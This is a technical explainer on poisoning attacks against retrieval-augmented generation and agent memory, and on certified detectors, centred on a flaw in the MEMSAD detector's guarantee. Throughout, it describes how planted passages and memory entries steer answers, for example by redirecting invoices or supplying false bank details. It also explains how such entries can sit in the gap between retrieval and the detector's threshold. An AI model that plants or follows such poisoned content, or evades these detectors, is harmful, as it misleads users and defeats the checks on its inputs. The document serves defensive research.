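# Certified detection of poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

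## Poisoned documents and the kinds of guarantee a detector can give

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using documents looked up for that query. The documents come from a store outside the model, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files, or pages from the web. Anyone who can add text to the store can therefore try to steer the answers without changing the model. A poisoned document is one that an attacker adds for this purpose, and a clean document is one that no attacker placed or altered. Many detectors try to tell the two apart, but most are supported only by experiments. A few come with a certificate, which is a proof that the detector behaves correctly whenever stated conditions hold. The value of such a proof depends on those conditions and on what "correctly" means.

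### One query through the pipeline

Take the query "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the running example of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (its embedding), has already processed every document in the store, and now it processes the query. The retriever compares the query's vector with each document's vector. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

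cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means greater similarity. The retriever returns the k documents with the highest values (top-k retrieval). The language model then takes those documents and the query as input and generates an answer.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Let the query have the embedding (1, 0) and a document about Apple's chief executive the embedding (3, 4). Their dot product is 3 and their lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.60. Suppose the other documents score as follows, with k = 2:

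| Document | Similarity to the query | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024" (poisoned) | 0.90 | – | 1 |
| "Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| "OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022" | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| "Tim Cook became CEO of Apple in 2011" | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |

Before the attack, the model reads the Altman and ChatGPT documents and answers "Sam Altman". Afterwards, the poisoned document replaces the ChatGPT document. The model now has two contradictory statements, and the false one has the later date.

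Some retrievers rank by the plain dot product, without dividing by length, as Zou and colleagues did by default. The Apple document would then score 3 and rank first in the table only because its vector is long. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found dot-product retrieval easier to attack than cosine retrieval, particularly for attackers who know the retriever's parameters.

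### Two conditions for a successful attack

A poisoned document has to reach the top k for the victim query (the query whose answer the attacker wants to change) and then change the answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) write them as the probability that the retriever returns the poisoned passages and the probability that, if it does, the model gives the attacker's answer. The product of the two is the probability that the attack succeeds. In the literature, "attack success rate" can refer to either stage or to both together, so a figure means little unless it is clear which is being measured.

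*PoisonedRAG* also tested attacks that meet only one of the two conditions. The store held 2,681,468 clean texts from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and the retriever returned five texts per query. When the attacker added only copies of the question itself, they filled all five places, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Texts optimised purely to force the answer never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. To meet both conditions, the attacker has a language model write a short false passage and puts the question in front of it. With five such texts per question, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

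In one comparison run, the false passage without the question in front of it took about half of the five places on Natural Questions and changed 69% of answers. On HotpotQA, a second dataset, it took nearly all of the places and changed every answer. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because false and true passages on the right subject can both be similar enough to the query to be retrieved without special effort.

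These numbers assume a limited attacker, who can add a few texts but cannot read the store or query the language model. In the harder, black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. The later *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one poisoned text per query, and its attack still changes answers on several datasets.

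### What later benchmarks add

PoisonedRAG, which first circulated in 2024, became the standard test. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveys 21 published defence evaluations, most of which use PoisonedRAG's texts or texts made by the same method. Several recent studies give reasons to interpret results on it cautiously.

An attack's success depends heavily on what else is in the store. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks and 7 defences on 15 datasets, with cosine similarity and k = 5. In their set-up, black-box PoisonedRAG changed 62% of answers on Natural Questions, well below the original 97%, a difference they attribute mainly to the language model. When they added more texts containing the correct answer, success fell to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one, because correct texts now competed for the same five places. A variant of the one-text attack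 above, which makes each text count for more, still succeeded 50% and 20% of the time, respectively.

The question at the front of each poisoned text also makes the text easier to detect. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original attackers' passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but RAGuard, a published filter that they re-implemented, went from missing 19.1% of them to missing 76.3%. Much of RAGuard's measured performance had therefore depended on the test passages including the question.

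An attack's measured success also depends on how outputs are scored. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved texts and resolves conflicts among them, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. String matching showed no benefit, since 60 outputs contained the attacker's answer both with and without the defence. When a language model judged whether the output endorsed that answer, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it. Many defended outputs had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.

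### Agents with memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions faces the same attack. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) models such an agent as a language model, a memory store, an encoder and a retrieval depth k, which is the RAG pipeline with memory entries in place of documents. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an email misstates the user's wishes and asks for outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that files the request as a user preference may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

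Memory adds a step at the start, since the agent has to write an entry before it can retrieve it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured writing, retrieval and use separately. GPT-5.5 stored the planted memory up to 99.8% of the time. When they chained all three steps and had a separate memory manager handle retrieval, the attacker's intended behaviour appeared in 41.0–73.9% of their behavioural evaluations. Yang and colleagues ran 155 multi-session task sequences through five memory systems and found all five susceptible, though to very different degrees. Because the systems often rewrite what they store, the team had to look for paraphrases and fragments of the planted text as well as exact copies. The attacker's exact words may therefore never appear in the memory entries that a detector inspects.

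The store also usually doesn't record where an entry came from. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying their origin.

### Where a detector sits

A detector can check a document before the system stores it, as MEMSAD does, or after the retriever returns it but before the model reads it, as *GuardRAG* (2026) does.

Checking documents before storage requires one test per document and keeps the store clean for every later query. But the target query is still unknown at that point, so Gowda uses a history of recent queries instead. After retrieval, the detector has the victim query and the documents competing to answer it, but it can examine only k documents and must run again for every query. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured detection times from under a millisecond to more than seven seconds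 per query. The slowest method checks retrieved documents against each other for contradictions.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a store holds 1,000 clean documents and 20 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 18 of the poisoned and 30 of the clean. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned documents flagged, is 18/20 = 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean documents flagged, is 30/1,000 = 3%. Despite these rates, 30 of the 48 flags are wrong, because clean documents far outnumber poisoned ones. On the Natural Questions store above, a false positive rate of 1% would throw out about 26,800 clean texts.

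Most detectors compute a score for each document and flag those above a threshold, so their detection and false positive rates depend on the threshold. AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose the poisoned documents score 0.90 and 0.60 and the clean ones score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30. The poisoned document scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. It is the same whether the threshold is 0.85, which catches one of the two poisoned documents, or 0.95, which catches neither.

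Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical texts to the length of clean ones and tested their own detector on them. Its AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts at the threshold it actually used. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%. Of the 21 evaluations in their survey, 12 report no false positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers can't tell how many clean documents were wrongly flagged.

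### Four promises

Proofs in this field establish quite different things, and papers use words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" for all of them.

A conditional flag guarantees that the detector will flag an individual poisoned document if a stated condition holds for that document. In MEMSAD, the document must be more similar to the victim query than any clean reference document is, by a sufficient margin. The guarantee of RAGSentinel, a filter from August 2026, depends on agreement among the retrieved documents. If the condition fails, the detector may still flag the document, but the proof does not guarantee it. The proof also does not limit how many clean documents the detector flags.

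A false-alarm bound limits how often a detector flags clean documents. The defender sets the threshold from the scores of known clean documents (calibration) so that a new clean document will exceed it with at most, say, 5% probability. This probability is an average over clean documents, so if contracts make up 5% of the store, a detector that flags every contract and nothing else meets the bound exactly. A detector that never flags anything also meets it, so the bound alone gives no protection. The actual false-alarm rate can also differ from the target. Kumar and Sahaym set two detectors to a nominal 1% and measured 0.3% for one and 10.3% for the other.

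Rejection by origin guarantees that the system will refuse any document without valid authorisation, such as a cryptographic signature, regardless of its content. The forged Cook document fails this check however plausible it sounds, but the same sentence would pass if an authorised editor signed it.

The last kind of guarantee is that the system's output stays the same, or within proven limits, as long as the attacker controls no more than a certain number of the retrieved documents. The best-known example is RobustRAG, which answers from each passage in isolation and then combines the answers. Such a system does not need to identify any poisoned documents. The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer is correct. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly when it was not under attack, so a perfect guarantee of this kind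 would also have preserved its wrong answers to the other 30%.

The distinction between detecting an attack and withstanding it comes from earlier work on adversarial patches, small regions of an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, that an attacker alters to fool a classifier. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) traces certified recovery, where the classifier must still give the right label, to Chiang and colleagues (2020). It traces certified detection, where an attack may change the label but must then set off an alarm, to *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020).

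*Minority Reports Defense* slides a 7×7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies each covered version. Wherever a 5×5 patch sits, the square covers it completely at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3×3 block, so the attacker can't influence those nine results. If the classifier gets all nine right, the true label has a unanimous block. The defense then raises an alarm if the attacker produces a unanimous block for any other label, and otherwise returns the true label. This guarantee depends on the classifier getting those nine covered images right, which McCoyd and colleagues could show for a large fraction of their test images, but not all.

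In the notation of *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), g is the classifier, v the alarm, x a clean image and x′ any version of it that the attacker can make. Recovery means g(x′) = g(x) for every x′. Detection means that whenever g(x′) ≠ g(x), the alarm v(x′) is on. Detection is the weaker guarantee, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) explains why this matters in practice: an attacker can set off the alarm every time and so stop the system from answering. But recovery is sometimes impossible, as *PatchCensor* (2021) points out, for instance when the patch covers the object that the classifier has to recognise. In RAG, the conditional flag corresponds to certified detection, and the unchanged answer to certified recovery. The correspondence is loose for the flag, since an image detector has to respond only when the label changes, while a document detector usually aims to flag poison whether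 or not it would have changed an answer.

### Four questions for any certificate

1. What may the attacker do? The number of poisoned documents often decides the matter. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that works from retrieval scores: with one poisoned passage in the context it intercepted 59 of 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer, and with five it intercepted none. Many defences assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, and Choudhary and colleagues defend this as the practical case. Yet in the standard *PoisonedRAG* test, poisoned texts held on average 4.8 of the 5 places on Natural Questions, so a certificate that needs an honest majority does not apply to the attack most often used to test defences. The attacker's knowledge matters as well, because an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, can do far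 better than a generic one.

2. What does the proof assume? There may be premises about the encoder, about the clean documents used for calibration, or about the users. Gowda, for example, assumes that the victim query is not an outlier with respect to the recorded query history, and notes that a colluding user who feeds crafted queries into that history voids the guarantee.

3. What does it promise? It may be a flag, a bound on false alarms, a rejection by origin or an unchanged answer, and it may apply to one document, to a retrieved set or only to an average over many documents.

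4. Can the defender check the condition without knowing which documents are poisoned? The image literature ran into this problem early, because most patch certificates start from an image known to be clean. In use, nobody knows that. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that under the existing masking-based recovery defences, once a patch has changed a certified image's label, the patched image can never itself earn a certificate. The certificate requires every masked version to agree with the unmasked prediction, and the mask that hides the patch brings back the original label, so agreement fails. Their own method does certify some patched images, reaching 35.1% adversarial certified accuracy on the ImageNet dataset for 16-pixel patches. For documents the difficulty is at least as great. A condition on how similar the poisoned document is to the victim query involves two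 unknowns, the document and the query, and a defender who already knew the first would have no need of a detector.

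## From a similarity gap to a guaranteed flag

A poisoned entry can't be retrieved unless it lies close to the victim query, so MEMSAD treats a new memory entry as suspect if it lies unusually close to users' recent queries. Its certificate, Lemma 8 of Gowda's paper, guarantees a flag when the entry is closer to the victim query than any clean reference entry is, by a large enough margin. According to the abstract, this guarantee holds "regardless of adversary strategy".

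The lemma is false as stated. Adding an assumption or using a different kind of threshold makes it true for a simplified version of the detector, but these changes are not enough for the version Gowda deployed.

### How MEMSAD scores an entry

The defender keeps a history H of recent queries and a reference set of clean entries. Gowda's timing test used 20 queries and took 0.8 milliseconds per entry, and the main experiments used 50 reference entries for a store of 1,000. When a candidate entry c arrives, the detector does the following:

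1. It computes the embedding E(c) and its cosine similarity to every query in H.
2. It takes the highest of these similarities, s_max(c), and their average, s_mean(c).
3. It combines them into one score, s(c) = α·s_max(c) + (1 − α)·s_mean(c). The deployed version sets α = ½, so each part counts for half.
4. It rejects c if s(c) > μ̂ + κσ̂. Here μ̂ is the mean of the same score over the reference entries, σ̂ is its spread (the standard deviation), and κ is the number of spreads that the defender allows, normally 2.

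With α = 1, only the highest similarity counts. This maximum-only version is easier to analyse, and the lemma fits it better.

The OpenAI example illustrates both scores. Suppose the history contains the victim query and two others, the reference set consists of the three clean documents from before, and the candidate is the forged text about Tim Cook.

| Entry | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" | "What is ChatGPT?" | "Who runs Apple?" | Highest | Average | Half-and-half |
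|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (clean) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT (clean) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Apple (clean) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cook (poisoned) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 |

For the maximum-only score, the clean entries have a mean of 0.78 and a spread of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.78 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.82. The Cook entry scores 0.90, so MEMSAD rejects it. For the half-and-half score, the mean is 0.69 and the spread is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.71. The Cook entry is again well above the threshold.

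The proof fails because each clean entry contributes to the maximum-only threshold through the query it is most similar to, which may not be the victim query. The Apple entry contributes 0.76, its similarity to the question about Apple, although its similarity to the victim query is only 0.60.

### The lemma

Lemma 8 uses the following quantities:

- q* is the victim query.
- s_adv = cos(E(c), E(q*)) is the poisoned entry's similarity to the victim query.
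- s̄ is the highest similarity that any clean reference entry has to the victim query.
- Δ_s = s_adv − s̄ is the similarity gap.
- η is an allowance for the error in estimating the threshold from a limited number of clean entries. The examples here use η = 0.02, close to Gowda's figure for 200 reference entries.

Suppose the victim query is in the history and is not an outlier there (Gowda's typical-query assumption). Then, by the lemma, MEMSAD flags c whenever

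Δ_s > κσ̂ + η.

In the OpenAI example, with the maximum-only score, s̄ is the Altman entry's 0.80. The gap of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 exceeds the required margin of 2 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the lemma correctly predicts the flag.

Such a result is attractive because it doesn't depend on the attacker's method. Only the entry's position relative to the victim query and the clean entries matters, whether a person wrote the entry or a program optimised it word by word.

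### The proof, line by line

Gowda's appendix proves the lemma in four steps.

The first step bounds the highest similarity from below. Because q* is in the history, s_max(c) is a maximum over a set that includes s_adv, so s_max(c) ≥ s_adv.

The second step bounds the average similarity from below. If the victim query resembles the rest of the history, an entry close to that query should also be reasonably close to the other queries. Gowda expresses this as s_mean(c) ≥ s̄ − η_mean, where the constant η_mean depends on κ and running statistics.

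The third step puts the two bounds into the score:

s(c) ≥ α(s̄ + Δ_s) + (1 − α)(s̄ − η_mean) = s̄ + αΔ_s − (1 − α)η_mean.

The last step compares this with the threshold. Let τ* be the threshold that the defender would get from unlimited clean data. With high probability, the measured threshold is at most τ* + η. Gowda then asserts that s̄ ≥ τ* − η, "by the construction of s̄ as a sample max". Subtracting gives

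s(c) − (μ̂ + κσ̂) ≥ αΔ_s − (1 − α)η_mean − 2η,

and MEMSAD flags the entry whenever the right-hand side is positive.

For the maximum-only score, α = 1 and the condition simplifies to Δ_s > 2η. In the OpenAI example, every line of the proof is correct if τ* equals the measured 0.82. The asserted inequality is then 0.80 ≥ 0.82 − 0.02, which holds with equality. The gap of 0.10 exceeds 2η = 0.04, and the Cook entry exceeds every threshold up to τ* + η = 0.84 by at least 0.06.

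But this condition omits the lemma's κσ̂ term. The threshold is κσ̂ above the mean clean score, so one would expect a poisoned entry to need a lead of about that size. The condition requires no such lead because the last step assumes that some clean entry's similarity to the victim query is already about as high as the threshold.

### A counterexample

The argument uses two different maxima. To get s̄, the defender fixes the victim query and takes the maximum similarity over clean entries. To get the threshold, the defender finds each clean entry's maximum similarity over queries, then computes the mean and spread of these maxima. s̄ can fall below that mean, because every clean entry can closely match its own best query while none is close to the victim query. The fact that a sample's maximum is never below its mean doesn't rule this out, since the two calculations concern different similarities.

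For example, an assistant's history might hold 20 queries on 20 unrelated subjects. Its clean entries cover 19 of these subjects, and each entry has a similarity of about 0.80 to the query it matches best, with a spread of 0.02. The twentieth query is for a supplier's bank details, which no clean entry covers, and no clean entry has a similarity to that query above 0.30. An attacker then submits an entry with false bank details. Its similarity to the twentieth query is 0.60, and its similarity to every other query is lower.

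| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity gap | 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gap required by the lemma | 2 × 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Poisoned entry's score (maximum-only) | | 0.60 |
| MEMSAD's threshold | 0.80 + 2 × 0.02 | 0.84 |

The gap is five times what the lemma requires, yet the entry is not flagged. When the user next asks for the bank details, the entry will rank first by a wide margin. The argument fails at the assertion about s̄, which would require 0.30 ≥ 0.82.

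These numbers are geometrically possible. If the 20 query vectors are mutually perpendicular, an entry's squared similarities to them can add up to at most 1. An entry with a similarity of 0.80 to its own query, 0.30 to the bank query and 0.10 to each of the other 18 has a total of 0.91. The victim query isn't an outlier either, because it's no further from the other queries than they are from one another. The half-and-half score doesn't help, because the poisoned entry, with 0.10 on the other queries, scores about 0.36, which is below both the clean entries' average of about 0.47 and the threshold of about 0.49.

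How often this happens in practice depends on how much similarity levels differ between queries, and research on ordinary search suggests that they differ a lot. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) notes that the score distribution of a single embedding-based retriever varies from query to query, so no one cut-off separates relevant from irrelevant documents for all queries. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2024) tried a single cut-off on raw scores, with 1,000 retrieved passages per query. For many queries, the cut-off kept either all 1,000 passages or none. A victim query on which even the best clean entry scores low is therefore not unusual. It is also a good target, because the attacker only has to outrank low-scoring entries.

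One of Gowda's results seems to conflict with the lemma. In a test with an attacker who knew the defence and swapped words for synonyms, Gowda reports that the lemma's condition still held for MINJA, an attack that plants memory entries through ordinary queries. The gap was 0.13, above the required margin of 0.08, yet 80% of the MINJA entries evaded detection. If the lemma is correct and every entry had a gap of 0.13, none should have evaded detection. The 0.13 may be an average, with some entries having smaller gaps. But if 80% of the entries had gaps of 0.08 or less, the other 20% would need an average gap of at least 0.33 to produce an overall average of 0.13.

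### Repairing the lemma

For the maximum-only score, the correct condition takes one line. If the victim query is in the history, MEMSAD flags c whenever s_adv > μ̂ + κσ̂. Substituting s_adv = s̄ + Δ_s gives

Δ_s > κσ̂ + (μ̂ − s̄).

The second term is how well an average clean entry matches its own best query, minus how well the best clean entry matches the victim query. For the bank details, this is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the attacker's entry would need a gap above 0.54, but its gap is 0.30.

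One repair is to assume that s̄ ≥ μ̂, meaning that at least one clean reference entry matches the victim query as well as the average entry matches its own best query. The second term is then zero or negative, so a gap above κσ̂ is enough. This condition uses only measured quantities, so it needs no allowance for calibration error. If s̄ may fall short of μ̂ by up to η, the condition becomes Δ_s > κσ̂ + η, the same margin as in Gowda's lemma. The OpenAI example meets the assumption, with s̄ = 0.80 and μ̂ = 0.78.

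A defender can check this assumption in advance, unlike the gap itself, because the check requires no poisoned entries. For each query in the history, the defender computes the highest similarity of any clean reference entry and compares it with μ̂. This separates the queries that the repaired lemma covers from those it doesn't, which would include the query about bank details.

The defender's choices of history size and reference set size both affect how long that second list gets. Adding queries to the history never lowers a clean entry's highest similarity, so μ̂ tends to rise as the history grows, while s̄ for any given query stays the same. A longer history is more likely to contain the victim query, but each query in it is less likely to satisfy s̄ ≥ μ̂. A small reference set can lower s̄. If only one entry in a store of 1,000 answers the victim query, a random draw of 50 reference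 entries misses it 95% of the time, and s̄ then drops to the similarity of a less relevant entry.

The other repair changes the detector. For every query q in the history, the defender computes the mean μ̂_q and spread σ̂_q of the reference entries' similarities to that query alone, and flags c if its similarity to any q exceeds μ̂_q + κσ̂_q. Both sides of the comparison now refer to the same query, and the argument about a sample maximum becomes valid: the highest clean similarity to q* can't be lower than the mean clean similarity to q*. If the gap exceeds κσ̂_q for the victim query, then

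s_adv = s̄ + Δ_s > μ̂_q + κσ̂_q,

and the detector flags the entry. The proof no longer needs the typical-query assumption. If the clean entries average 0.25 on the bank query with a spread of 0.03, the threshold for that query is 0.31, and the false entry at 0.60 is far above it.

Some search literature also supports per-query scales. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* converted raw similarities to a scale comparable across queries, and a single cut-off then kept a more balanced number of passages per query. But a poison detector of this kind would reject the documents that stand out as relevant, which a search filter is meant to keep.

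Suppose 49 of 50 reference entries are irrelevant to a query and score 0.10 on it, and the one relevant entry scores 0.60. The mean is 0.11, the spread 0.07 and the threshold 0.25. This threshold would reject the next genuine entry on that subject, which would score about 0.60, and would also reject the clean reference entry if someone submitted it again. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) raises the same difficulty for any classifier that uses only embeddings, since it can confuse relevant clean documents with poisoned ones when both lie close to the query. Using many thresholds increases the overall false positive rate, which could reach 20% with 20 queries and a 1% rate for each threshold.

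A more lenient variant sets each threshold a fixed margin above the best clean entry for that query. The detector then measures the gap directly, and the guarantee holds by definition. With a margin of 0.14, the threshold in the last example rises from 0.25 to 0.74. A genuine entry at 0.60 passes, but so does a poisoned one at 0.70. The first genuine entry on a new subject is still a problem. If the user saves the supplier's true bank details in the same words as the attacker's entry, with only the digits changed, the two entries will have nearly the same embedding and gap, so the detector will reject both or accept both.

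### The deployed score needs a larger gap

So far the repairs concern the maximum-only score. With the half-and-half score, α = ½, and the proof's final inequality guarantees a flag only if

½Δ_s − ½η_mean − 2η > 0, which means Δ_s > η_mean + 4η.

Lemma 8 instead has κσ̂ + η on the right-hand side. The proof does not show that the first quantity is smaller than the second, and it can be much larger.

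Whether the proof guarantees a flag depends on the size of η_mean. The bound s_mean(c) ≥ s̄ − η_mean is always true for a large enough η_mean, so assuming it rules nothing out until η_mean has a value. For a given entry, η_mean has to be at least s̄ − s_mean(c). In the OpenAI example that is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15, so the proof requires a gap above 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. The stated condition, using the half-and-half spread of 0.01, requires only 0.04. The Cook entry's gap, 0.10, lies between the two. MEMSAD does flag the entry, as the table showed, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

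With a more varied history, the proof's condition can become impossible to meet. In the earlier example of the assistant with 20 unrelated queries, the attacker might choose a victim query that the store covers well, with s̄ = 0.80. A poisoned entry that scores 0.90 on this query and 0.10 on the other 19 has an average of 0.14. Then η_mean is at least 0.66, and the proof requires a gap above 0.74. No cosine exceeds 1, so the largest possible gap here is 0.20. The half-and-half detector catches this entry, with a score of 0.52 against a threshold of about 0.49, but the certificate covers no such entry, not even an exact copy of the question.

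The detector itself fails in other stores. Suppose most queries concern one broad topic to which all the clean entries are related. The clean entries still reach about 0.80 on their best queries, but now average 0.40 over the whole history, which gives a half-and-half score of 0.60. With a spread of 0.02, the threshold is 0.64. The same poisoned entry still scores 0.52, which is now below the threshold, so it isn't flagged. Its gap is still 0.10, and the lemma's margin is 0.06. The first repair doesn't prevent this, because s̄ = 0.80 is well above the mean score of 0.60.

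The typical-query assumption is meant to exclude such a case, in which the victim query is unlike the rest of the history, but the attacker chooses that query and can use an unusual one for a targeted attack. An entry written for a single question tends to have a high maximum similarity and a low average, so the averaging half of the score makes it harder to flag. For the deployed score, a sound version of the first repair would assume that s̄ ≥ μ̂ and that η_mean is known, and would require a gap above η_mean + 2κσ̂. Dropping the average would simplify the guarantee, but Gowda's comparisons of different settings favoured the combined score.

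### When the victim query is missing from the history

All of these versions rely on the proof's first step, which requires the victim query to be in the history when the entry arrives. MEMSAD tests an entry once, before storage. If a user first asks the victim query after that test, or asked it so long ago that newer queries have pushed it out of the history, the inequality s_max(c) ≥ s_adv is not guaranteed.

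One example from Gowda's experiments is AgentPoison, an attack whose entries surface for queries that contain a particular trigger phrase. The entries' similarity is about 0.45 to ordinary queries and 0.78 to queries with the trigger. At its usual setting, MEMSAD caught none of these entries when the history contained ordinary queries and all of them when it contained triggered ones. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add triggered queries to the history.

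A less extreme case is a history that contains a paraphrase q′ of the victim query. Some of the guarantee then survives, and Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, supplies the formula for how much. If ρ is the similarity between q′ and q*, then

cos(E(c), E(q′)) ≥ ρ·s_adv − √((1 − ρ²)(1 − s_adv²)).

In terms of angles, the entry's angle to the paraphrase is at most its angle to the victim query plus the angle between the two queries. Schubert describes the bound as tight, so no better one exists without further information about the vectors. For the Cook entry, with s_adv = 0.90, it gives these values:

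| Similarity between the paraphrase and the victim query | Lowest possible similarity of the entry to the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (the victim query itself) | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |

If the maximum-only threshold stays at 0.82, the guarantee holds only for a near-duplicate. A paraphrase at 0.95 might still expose the entry, since their similarity can be as high as 0.99 by Schubert's corresponding upper bound. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, in which their similarity is only 0.72.

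### What a defender can know in advance

When an entry arrives, the defender could calculate its gap for every query in the history. That requires the entry's similarities to all those queries, which MEMSAD also uses to compute its score. The defender can therefore run the detector to find out whether it flags the entry, so the lemma can't change the decision about any individual entry.

In certified detection for images, by contrast, the defender can run the certification check on a clean image before any attack. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues define the check so that one success covers every harmful variant of that image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sets a limit on how far an attacker may alter an input and proves that the detector refuses every adversarial input within that limit, though the detector also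 refuses some clean inputs. Both guarantees apply to attacks that haven't happened yet. MEMSAD's lemma covers only entries with a large enough similarity gap, and the attacker controls the size of that gap.

With the maximum-only detector, we can calculate in advance, for each query, the range of similarities at which a new entry can be retrieved without necessarily being flagged. The lower end is the k-th highest similarity already in the store, which the entry must beat to enter the top k. The upper end is MEMSAD's threshold, and the entry avoids a flag only if its similarity to every query in the history is no higher than this. In the OpenAI example, with k = 2, the range runs from 0.70 to 0.82. An entry at 0.81 would outrank the Altman entry and, if its other similarities were lower, would pass. For the bank details, the range runs from 0.30 or less up to 0.84.

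A defender can list these ranges without having seen any poisoned entries. A range closes completely only if the k-th best clean entry reaches the threshold. The detector would then also reject the best clean entries for that query, except any exactly at the threshold.

The repaired lemma is most useful at the design stage, when a defender can compare the required margin with the gaps that real attacks produce. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured such a gap for a very simple attack, in which a language model wrote three short false conversations for each of 120 questions about a user's chat history. The model reused each question's key words but did not optimise the text against the retriever. The false memories were 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, and a false memory ranked first for every question. The lemma's gap would be smaller than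 0.32 if some other clean memory was closer to the question than the genuine evidence. Still, a gap near that size would easily exceed a margin of 0.06 or 0.08, so for queries that meet the assumption s̄ ≥ μ̂, a maximum-only detector with the question in its history should catch an attack like this.

Karunanidhi used the measurement to test a different defence, which ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity and trust in the channel they came through. With the shipped weights, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The attack's gap was 0.32, and the defence made almost no difference. The agent answered 31.7% of the questions correctly with it and 30.0% without it, compared with 85.0% before the attack. Comparing the gaps required only the weights and one measurement, and Karunanidhi writes that this should have been done before choosing the weights.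 A defender considering MEMSAD could do the same by writing harmless test entries for the queries in the history, measuring their gaps, and counting how many exceed κσ̂ + (μ̂ − s̄).

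## Setting the threshold from clean documents

MEMSAD computes its threshold, μ̂ + κσ̂, from a sample of clean entries, so a different sample gives a different threshold. In the OpenAI example, the three clean documents have maximum-only scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and the threshold is 0.82. Replacing the Apple document with a less suspicious clean document, which scores 0.60, lowers the mean to 0.73 but raises the spread to 0.11, so the threshold rises to 0.95. The same forged Cook entry, which scores 0.90, then passes.

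With 50 reference entries, the threshold varies less, but the variation still changes how many clean entries the detector rejects and how many poisoned ones it catches. Clean entries alone are enough to set a limit on false rejections in advance, but limiting missed poisoned entries requires information about attacks.

### How far off the threshold can be

Gowda's Theorem 11 compares the measured threshold τ_N, based on N clean entries, with the threshold τ* that unlimited clean data would give. With probability at least 1 − δ,

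|τ_N − τ*| ≤ σ · (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) · √(2 ln(4/δ)).

Here σ is the true spread of clean scores. The first term in the bracket covers the error in the mean, and the second covers the error in the spread, which counts κ times. For N = 50, κ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to 1.02σ. Gowda gives the bound as 0.044, so σ must be about 0.043. The other sample sizes imply nearly the same spread, and adding 2σ to each bound gives the similarity gap that the original lemma requires:

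| Clean entries | Bound on the error | Observed error | Implied spread | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.10 |

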